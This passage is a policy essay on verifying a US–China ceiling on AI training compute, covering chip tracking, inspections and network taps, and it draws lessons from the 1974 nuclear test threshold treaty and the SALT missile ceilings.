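The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips using the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. About 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips would still be missing.

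Each party would declare its data centres. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could begin immediately if the host country agreed.

Servers at known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips need better protection against tampering first. Existing chips can already prove simpler facts, such as that they are genuine NVIDIA products with the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a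 Data Center Security Property*.

Satellites can help find undeclared sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten base that limit on an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Satellite images can also expose false or outdated claims about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the construction visible in the images. Detection is less reliable when sites are deliberately concealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

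### Why larger runs are easier to catch

A higher ceiling gives investigators more time to find a hidden cluster before its training run exceeds the limit. The table shows how long they would have if the cluster ran at 40% utilisation.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s | 1 million hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
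| 10^28 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 10^29 | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years |

Under MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster too small for satellites to detect could exceed the limit within days. Under a ceiling of 10^28, a violator would have to gather all of the roughly one million untraceable chips, supply them with about 1.4 gigawatts and run them for most of a year. Chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100 would cut each time in the table by 60%.

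Three Berkeley professors made a similar estimate in Mint. They belong to the group behind the October 2026 report on a "hardwired pause", which would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models. They write that training a model well beyond the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. This is consistent with a simple calculation, in which a run of 10^28 FLOP takes a little over a year on 300,000 chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100. An evader would also have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else all that time. But the professors concede that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and that a pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips.

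A high ceiling would give governments longer to notice a forbidden run, but might leave them less time to respond if they missed it. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post about enforcing a pause, argues that existing models help researchers build the next ones, so progress speeds up as models approach dangerous capabilities. A violator who started from the stronger models that a high ceiling allows would therefore need less time to reach those capabilities.

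### Checking what a known site computes

The companies most able to exceed a high ceiling already own large, visible data centres. Inspectors would know where these are but would have to find out what the companies run in them.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a record of every job, and verifiers check whether the records are true. The owner then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. A site with a million H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. It would have to account for 21% of its chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^28 FLOP, 92% to rule out 10^27, and 99.99% to rule out 10^24.

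These shares are minimums. If the unexplained chips could run at 60% utilisation, the site would have to account for 47% of its time under a ceiling of 10^28. If the country had ten such sites, they would have to account for 92% of their combined time even at 40% utilisation, because a single training run could use chips at all of them.

Human inspectors could check AI companies' records without new equipment. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and data on chip use. They could also question employees and visit data centres. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

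This would reveal trade secrets to a rival government. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can already steal most of them. A company may still refuse to hand over what a spy would have to work to get, and Washington currently restricts chip sales to slow China down. Inspecting military sites would be harder still, and Barnett doubts that states would let inspectors into sensitive military data centres, even if they had nothing to hide there.

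Network taps are meant to protect those secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a design in which a simple device reads the data moving between servers and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data change. The other government receives the hash, while the data centre keeps the data. That government later picks some hashes at random, and the data centre's owner must enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection. These computers rerun the work and report only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the job was training or inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect similar evidence but does not try to solve the problem of undeclared chips.

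Random checks work better against large runs. Suppose auditors check one record in 10,000 and always recognise a false one. A run that leaves 5,000 false records has a 39% chance of being caught, and one that leaves 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. Someone who wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain.

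A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since it could also come from faulty hardware or software. The checks deter less if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, but treating every fault as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya wants tests to show which false alarms are common, and an agreed procedure for investigating them. A ceiling set above today's largest runs would give the parties time to learn how often honest sites trigger alarms.

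A secure processor could also sit next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists counting FLOP across several chips as one possible use, and a ceiling requires that count.

A cruder option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not efficiently as part of a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

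None of these methods is certain to work against a determined state. A developer can split a run among several sites or disguise it as inference. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and doubt that outside signals such as power consumption can reliably distinguish one kind of work from another. Cankaya thinks checking only a model's total training FLOP would not be enough to prevent covert development, and wants records detailed enough to identify every piece of work the chips do.

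### Comparing development times with the headroom

The published estimates depend heavily on whether a method needs new equipment.

| Method | What it measures | Readiness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners and locations of chips | Most owners already traced | Work must start early (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Visits to declared sites | Number of chips | Usable now | Immediate (Scher and Thiergart) |
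| Inspectors inside companies | Jobs, code and plans | Usable now | No development needed (Choussat and Khoja) |
| Network taps | Data moving between servers | Designs and early prototypes | One to two years (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Secure processors added to chips | Memory contents, FLOP used | Proposed designs | Under two years, then retrofitting (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Location reporting by new chips | Approximate location | Needs better security | Years for new hardware (Cankaya) |

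The figure of one to two years for network taps comes from Alexander's account of Plan A's verification supplement. He favours the plan and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. Cankaya wants governments to be able to deploy the taps in weeks or months, but that is a design goal, not a forecast of when the taps will be ready.

The work could take longer. The hardware firm Amodo Design, which is building prototypes for Plan A, divided the job into 17 parts. Only four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track, according to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic questions engineers still have to answer, including whether the optical signal needs amplification after a tap splits it and how quickly factories could make the devices.

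If a one- to two-year project had started in October 2026, the taps would be ready between October 2027 and October 2028. On the trends projected from Grok 4, training runs would reach a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP between May 2027 and April 2028. The taps would be ready in time only if development went quickly and training compute grew slowly. Runs would reach 10^29 FLOP between October 2028 and May 2030, so the taps would be ready in time under most combinations of these estimates. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP leaves no time to develop the taps, so governments would have to rely on human inspectors.

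In practice the margins are smaller, because those dates are for releases and training starts months earlier. To finish a two-year project by the time runs reach 10^28, governments would have had to start between May 2025 and April 2026 at the latest. For 10^29, they would have to start between October 2026 and May 2028 at the latest.

They could save time by equipping the largest sites first. Finishing a run of 10^28 FLOP within a year would take about 790,000 H100s, and few sites are that large. Smaller sites could wait until developers could combine enough of them into one run.

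### What governments may lose by waiting

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI while they wait. He classifies possible setbacks by how hard they would be to reverse. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind. Chips that had spread to many owners would be much harder to recover, and better algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

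A dangerous model is a lasting problem because its owner can't prove to other states that every copy is gone. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A few chips are enough to run such a model, so inspectors would also have to watch clusters far too small to train one.

Headroom could make hidden chips a bigger problem. Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips if they expect restrictions, and a ceiling announced years before it binds gives them time. Even if the hidden share stays the same, the number of hidden chips grows with the world's supply. Suppose one country hides 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, or about 300,000, and each is as fast as an H100. A run of 10^28 FLOP on those chips would take 2.6 years. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a country hiding the same share two years later would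 have 1.9 million chips and could finish the run in five months.

Governments can prevent much of this by registering chips as soon as they sign an agreement, however high the ceiling is. Barnett thinks governments can keep their options open at relatively small cost if they act soon. But registration would not stop companies from improving their algorithms or training more dangerous models below the ceiling. On those two points, his argument still counts against a high ceiling, even if the parties track every chip.

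### Who would build it?

Inspections will cost money from the start, even though they will find no violations while training runs remain far below the ceiling. Cankaya expects verification will have to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. Companies would also have to admit inspectors from a rival country.

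A government that wants the ceiling to hold therefore has a reason to put off the expense until runs get closer. If it underestimates how fast they are growing, it will start too late. A government that may want to escape the ceiling has a stronger reason to delay, because it can later refuse to comply on the grounds that nobody can check its rivals. Governments can take many years to agree on verification after signing a limit, as they did with the 1974 limit on nuclear tests, which took 16 years.

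The best reasons to build verification early are its other uses. Barnett points out that governments need much the same equipment to slow or steer AI development as to stop it. Scher and Thiergart add that many of the methods also work for domestic regulation, and that good verification can encourage governments to reach an agreement.

Choussat and Khoja would impose a slowdown first, enforce it with human inspectors and use the time to develop better tools. Inspectors would then have something to enforce from the start. A high ceiling also gives the parties time to develop tools, but puts less pressure on them to do so. Lower trigger thresholds, like those in Aguirre's plan, could supply some of that pressure. They apply to runs and data centres that already exist, so governments would need a way to check compliance years before anyone reached a ceiling of 10^28 or 10^29.

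## What did the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests achieve?

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons with a yield (the energy an explosion releases) above 150 kilotons. That equals 150,000 tons of TNT, or about ten Hiroshima bombs. A 1963 treaty had already confined their tests to underground sites but set no limit on size. The new treaty ended very large tests and eventually brought each country's scientists to the other's test site. But both militaries had little use for very large tests by then, and the two governments took 16 years to agree on how to check the limit.

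### Why 150 kilotons?

Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the Soviet Foreign Ministry, counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, or five a year in total (*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, 2007). The largest Soviet underground tests had probably reached about 3,000 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). The limit therefore had a headroom factor of only 0.05, which put it far below the frontier, unlike the training-compute ceilings discussed here. It resembled a ceiling above the frontier because it forbade little that either military still wanted to do. By the early 1970s, Timerbaev writes, both sides had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads.

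Officials in Washington expected little from such a limit. In March 1974 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that a threshold near 140 kilotons would be an "international laughing matter" unless the parties also promised to lower it. They called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". They still thought it was the safest test limit to offer, partly because the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads, opposed it much less than a complete ban. Both would oppose a high threshold least. This is direct evidence that a high limit is easier to agree on, at least inside one government.

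Accounts differ on how the two sides arrived at 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine write that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after the Secretary of Defense insisted. Timerbaev's diary records a second-hand story that the American military wanted 600 kilotons, and that the figure then fell to 200 and finally to 150. American documents fit the first account better. A month before the summit, Kissinger (1974) told the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* that the threshold must be at least 100 kilotons. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission asked for a seismic magnitude of 5.8, which by Lodal and Sonnefeldt's conversion is a little over 140 kilotons in hard rock. But the same magnitude would have allowed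 far larger tests in Nevada, so the 600-kiloton figure may have had some basis.

Van der Vink and Paine say that stations outside the testing country could have monitored compliance with any of the three American figures, so verification didn't require a limit as high as 150 kilotons. They think that figure was chosen because it hardly disturbed the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. The Soviet Union could test on a remote Arctic island, whereas the largest underground tests in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas.

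The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted a complete test ban. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit, he calls his acceptance of 150 kilotons a big concession and suggests committing to seek a full ban within four or five years. Kissinger refused to set a date, and the two sides promised only to keep talking. Both leaders wanted something to sign because they could not yet agree on limits for their missiles.

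### The 21 months before the limit applied

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. The official reason for the delay was to give negotiators time to write a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers used to dig canals or free trapped gas. Any such explosion could double as a weapons test, so the companion treaty, signed in May 1976, set the same 150-kiloton limit on each one. It also gave foreign observers the right to attend group explosions totaling more than 150 kilotons.

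The weapons laboratories used the delay to test large weapons before the limit took effect. Kissinger's memorandum ordered the American agencies to plan to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by January 1976. According to van der Vink and Paine, the United States then tested prototypes at two to seven times the treaty limit, or roughly 300 to 1,050 kilotons. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that these tests had provided enough data for the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles and for the B83 bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. The treaty therefore did not constrain a whole generation of large weapons. A compute ceiling with a delayed start date would likewise let developers finish a few runs above it before it took effect.

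### Measuring an explosion from another continent

An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does. Its fastest waves, called P waves, pass through the Earth's interior and reach stations thousands of kilometres away. In the 1970s American analysts used them to estimate yield in two steps. They first calculated a magnitude at each station and averaged the results:

magnitude = log(*A* ÷ *T*) + *C*

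Here *A* is the height of the largest swing in the first few seconds, *T* is the length of one cycle of the wave, and *C* corrects for distance. They then converted the magnitude into a yield:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants *a* and *b* came from explosions of known size, mainly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The bias correction accounts for differences in geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that unusually hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. Without a correction, a Soviet test looked much larger than an identical American one. American scientists had seen this kind of error in 1965, when the Nevada formula put their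 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

As a remedy, the treaty's original protocol required each country to hand over geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, which would have let the other side calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only at ratification, and the United States did not ratify. It received the Soviet data in June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect.

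### The charges of cheating

As soon as the limit applied, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel conceded that the formula for estimating yields needed a bias correction, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

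Correcting for only half the bias in seismic magnitude still leaves a large error in yield. Magnitude is logarithmic, so halving the bias reduces the factor by which yield is overestimated only to its square root. If seismic estimates overstated yields at the Soviet site as much as at the Alaskan one, by a factor of 3.75, a legal test of 150 kilotons would have appeared to be about 560 kilotons with no correction and about 290 with half the correction.

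From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and the treaty as a warning against signing agreements before verification is secure. The Office of Technology Assessment instead found the Soviet tests consistent with compliance. Of more than 200, about ten had a best estimate above the limit, all within the scatter expected from tests at 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Van der Vink directed the Office's study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support. Livermore's statistical studies also found a pattern consistent with compliance, and they are better support because a weapons laboratory had little reason to favour the Soviet side.

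The dispute was also about random error, which differs from one measurement to the next. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning 95% of readings fall between half and twice the true yield. The Office of Technology Assessment thought analysts could reduce this error by combining several types of seismic wave, and reduce it further after calibration.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range of 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test |
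|---|---|---|
| P waves alone | 2 | 75 to 300 kilotons |
| Several types of wave | 1.5 | 100 to 225 kilotons |
| Several types of wave, calibrated site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons |

A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that a country that cheated could not control whether the error made its test look smaller or larger. A smaller violation was more likely to go undetected, but repeating it raised the risk of being caught. With an uncertainty factor of two, a 200-kiloton test would measure 150 or less about 21% of the time, and five in a row would do so about once in 2,500 attempts. These odds depend on removing the geological bias first, because it shifts every measurement in the same direction.

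### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic stations with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield. The administration put CORRTEX's uncertainty factor at 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic stations could do about as well once both sides had calibrated the test sites. An error of one metre in the distance to the bomb also changed the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons.

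The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and proposed comparing the methods on real explosions. Each country would host one test and let the other measure it. The first took place in Nevada in August 1988. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The State Department declared the test within the limit. A reading slightly above 150 was well within the method's error, and critics of the administration had defended Soviet tests on the same grounds.

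The second test followed in Kazakhstan in September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance.

The two governments agreed on new protocols in June 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these provided for seismic monitoring and on-site measurement of the shock wave for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the new protocols.

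### What did the limit prevent?

If both countries had kept testing above 150 kilotons at their earlier rate of five a year, they would have held about 70 such tests between 1976 and 1990. The limit probably prevented far fewer, because demand for large tests was already falling. Missiles were becoming more accurate, so they needed less explosive power to destroy a target. Designers had also learned to predict how a large weapon would perform from tests of smaller ones, much as better training methods let AI developers get more from a permitted amount of compute.

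In the 14 years after the limit took effect, the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. American policy was to test at design yields right up to 150 kilotons, according to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the test treaties with important environmental and arms control benefits, but says they did not stop either country from developing new types of warhead.

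Officials defended the limit as having military value. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* argues that it prevented tests of new or existing weapons beyond a fraction of a megaton (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons), and so limited the power of new warheads. That is true of designs that needed a full-size test after 1976, but not of those that both countries had rushed to test beforehand. The environmental benefit is easier to accept. Timerbaev recalls that large underground tests had several times released radioactive material across borders, in breach of the 1963 treaty. Smaller tests could leak too, as two Soviet ones did in 1989.

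### Did it help or delay a complete ban?

States concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. The threshold treaty laid some of the groundwork for it. The two countries exchanged data on their test sites for the first time because of the threshold treaty, and the joint experiment showed that rival weapons laboratories could admit each other's scientists without revealing warhead designs.

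The treaty did less to bring about the seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, which were more useful for policing a complete ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that Paine worked for, arranged the first three with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 more, while complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory.

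Van der Vink and Paine argue that the threshold treaty became a means of delaying further limits. Carter had withdrawn it from the Senate to pursue a complete ban, partly because he feared that opponents would attach conditions to ratification. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, instead said that the threshold treaty needed better verification before anything further could follow. CORRTEX was useful for delay because it works only beside an explosion that the host country has announced, so it can't detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw this limitation as a virtue, since time spent on CORRTEX made it easier to resist demands for a complete ban. When Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in 1990, he asked for a further, undefined period of implementation before any new limits.

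The underlying cause of the delay was probably the Reagan administration's opposition to a complete ban. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) reports that the administration flatly rejected one for the foreseeable future, with the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories. Without the threshold treaty, the administration would have found other objections. But the treaty gave it a respectable one, and for most of the 1980s seems to have done more to postpone a complete ban than to prepare for it.

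Testing stopped for reasons other than the 150-kiloton limit. The 1989 leaks set off a protest movement in Kazakhstan, and Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium in 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. In 1992 the US Congress voted to end American tests after 1996 unless another country tested.

A treaty with a falling limit might have helped more. The Office of Technology Assessment outlined one that would start at 10 kilotons, set up a monitoring network able to police a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, and lower the limit as experience accumulated. The 1974 treaty had no such schedule, and Lodal and Sonnefeldt had warned that this omission would make it laughable.

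### How far the precedent carries

Verification followed the high limit, but the limit did little to speed it up. The technical work went quickly whenever both governments wanted it. Negotiators wrote the original treaty in about three weeks, and the new protocols came only two and a half years after the December 1987 decision to hold the joint experiment. Parties to a compute ceiling could avoid the worst of the delay by exchanging calibration data when they sign the agreement instead of when they ratify it. They could also copy the joint experiment, with each side estimating the size of a training run that the other has measured directly. Estimates of training compute vary with the method, so without such a trial, honest developers near the limit could be accused of exceeding it, as Soviet testers were.

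The United States and the Soviet Union could wait for a verification system because neither was under growing pressure to test above 150 kilotons. Training compute is growing so fast that a verification system that took 16 years from October 2026 would arrive more than a decade after training runs reached even a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP. The two countries could also roughly check each other's tests from the first day, because seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government cooperates. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so the parties to a compute ceiling would depend much more on inspections, which the two countries did without for 14 years.

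## Did the high missile ceilings of the 1970s license a build-up?

Less than five months after they signed the test limit, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ceilings for their nuclear missiles and bombers. Critics said the ceilings were so high that both sides would build up to them. Declassified records partly support this criticism. American leaders used the ceilings to defend spending on weapons, and Soviet forces later rose almost exactly to one of the limits. But both countries had planned their main weapons before the ceilings existed.

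### From Vladivostok to SALT II

President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed near Vladivostok in November 1974 on ceilings that would last through 1985. Each side could have up to 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers). Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs, warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. The joint statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), mentions an agreed number without giving it, and promises talks by 1980–81 at the latest on further limits and reductions.

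The two sides took until June 1979 to turn this outline into a treaty, SALT II. They disagreed about weapons that the 1974 terms had not clearly covered. According to a briefing paper in the Ford Presidential Library, Moscow wanted to count long-range cruise missiles launched from aircraft toward the limit, while Washington thought it applied only to ballistic missiles. A similar dispute over a Soviet bomber, the Backfire, lasted the whole period (Croker, 2012). In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed significant reductions, but Moscow rejected them (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

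The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, keeps the ceiling at 2,400 until January 1981, then lowers it to 2,250, a cut of only 6%. It also extends the 1,320 limit to bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Within that limit, each side can have up to 1,200 MIRVed ballistic missiles, at most 820 of them land-based.

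The United States did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Presidents Carter and Reagan nevertheless promised to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both countries honoured the terms until 1986, though the Soviet Union never reduced its total to 2,250. Reagan abandoned the limits that year, and in November the United States exceeded the 1,320 limit by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

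### How high were the ceilings?

*SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974) gave the White House figures for the forces at the time of the accord. The two governments exchanged their own figures when they signed SALT II.

| Strategic delivery vehicles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| December 1974 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Headroom factor of the 2,400 ceiling | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| June 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |

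The overall ceiling was therefore slightly above one side's existing forces and slightly below the other's. Neither side's total changed much in the next five years. The American headroom depends on which bombers one counts. Leon Sloss, a State Department official on a fellowship at a Washington think tank, counted 2,147 American delivery vehicles, which would give a headroom factor of 1.12.

The limit on MIRVed missiles left the Soviet Union far more room. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to reconstruct the Soviet force of land-based intercontinental missiles. Only ten of these missiles had MIRVs in 1974, so the limit of 1,320 had a headroom factor of 132. The warhead totals below are his count of each type of missile multiplied by the number of warheads that type carried.

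| Soviet land-based missiles | All missiles | With MIRVs | Warheads on the MIRVed missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,166 | 10 | 80 |
| 1979 | 1,416 | about 580 | about 3,700 |
| 1986 | 1,398 | 778 | 5,500 |

The first row leaves out some older missiles, so the apparent rise in the total after 1974 is mostly new missiles replacing old ones, but the number of warheads did rise. By the mid-1970s the United States had also finished converting its land-based force to MIRVs, and that force had about 2,200 warheads. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union was then adding around 500 warheads a year. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall because it had so many on submarines and bombers.

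### The charge that the ceilings became targets

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, led the criticism. He had objected to the first SALT agreements in 1972, which limited missile launchers but not MIRVs or the modernisation of existing weapons. He warned that, "far from curbing the arms race", the agreements would probably speed up the technological competition, according to documents published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. In the same documents, Henry Kissinger writes that the agreements would slow the Soviet Union while the United States could "gear up for a major new program".

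Jackson thought the Vladivostok accord's ceiling of 2,400 was too high and wanted Congress to send the accord back for renegotiation, according to a December 1974 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Earlier that year, President Nixon had told Jackson that he too hoped for equality at reduced levels (*Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*).

*SALT Two* (Sloss 1978), written within months of the accord, explains how a ceiling could cause a build-up. If the Soviet Union kept 2,400 delivery vehicles and the United States had fewer, American leaders would feel pressure to catch up, even though they had for years shown little interest in adding launchers. Sloss calculated that the United States could deploy up to 665 new systems: about 250 to reach the ceiling, 200 to replace obsolete bombers and the rest to replace old missiles.

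The same critics expected the competition to shift to whatever the accord did not limit. The accord restricted neither the number of warheads on each missile nor the weight a missile could carry. Soviet engineers increased the load of their largest missile from eight warheads to ten. By 1986 this had added 556 warheads on 278 missiles without using any more of the missile allowance.

Accuracy improved too. Analysts measure it by the radius within which half of the warheads land. To compare how well warheads can destroy an enemy missile in its underground silo, they often use

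power against a silo ∝ yield^(2/3) ÷ radius²

The ten-warhead version of the older Soviet heavy missile carried 0.4-megaton warheads with a radius of 0.7 kilometres, and its successor carried 0.5-megaton warheads with a radius of 0.37 kilometres. By this formula, each new warhead was about four times as powerful against a silo, but the treaty still counted each missile as one. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) forecast that improved systems would replace nearly all Soviet intercontinental forces within a decade.

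### The reply that they cut off something larger

Ford argued that the ceilings should be compared with the forces each side would have built without an accord. He told reporters on 2 December that the ceilings were well below those levels. Minutes of the National Security Council (1974) from the same day show that he based this on the intelligence agencies' minimum, median and maximum estimates of future Soviet forces, all of which were above the new limit. The director of central intelligence, William Colby, said the same was true for MIRVs, but warned that many of the projections were matters of judgement and open to attack.

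The figures exchanged in June 1979 put the number of Soviet missiles counted as MIRVed at 752, far below the 1,320 ceiling. This was also a quarter less than the 1,000 that Moscow had wanted in a five-year agreement, which suggests that 1,000 was not its minimum programme, as Kissinger had told the meeting it was. Podvig cites other projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, but his data imply about 6,500 for 1986, including those on missiles without MIRVs. The ceilings may explain some of the difference, but the Soviet Union fell behind the forecasts years before it reached the ceilings.

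Sloss calculated that the Soviet Union would need to deploy 120 MIRVed missiles a year to have 1,320 after 11 years. At its peak it had deployed 250 to 300 missiles a year, so the accord did hold it below the rate its factories could support. But he doubted that either government would have gone far beyond 2,400, because both were concentrating on replacing old missiles. Between 1974 and 1979 the Soviet Union added about 114 land-based MIRVed missiles a year.

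Supporters also said that fixed limits would make military planning less fearful. Sloss accepted this for numbers of missiles, but noted that planners' worst cases involved accuracy, submarine detection and warheads per missile. He proved right about accuracy. American intelligence estimated the radius of the improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres, when tests showed 350 to 400. By the formula above, overestimating their accuracy this much roughly doubled their apparent power against silos. Podvig argues that the resulting fear for America's own missiles helped to justify two new ones, the MX and the Trident II.

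Another defence of the high ceilings was that Moscow would not agree to lower ones. Kissinger said that if Congress wanted lower ceilings, it should first vote up to $10 billion for an arms build-up, to give Moscow a reason to agree. By this argument, the high ceiling had avoided that expense.

### What American officials said in private

In August 1974, Kissinger sought a shallow agreement. According to a record in the Ford Presidential Library, he told Ford that he wanted "a ceiling on strategic forces beyond which we wouldn't go anyway", and explained that the United States couldn't sustain an arms race.

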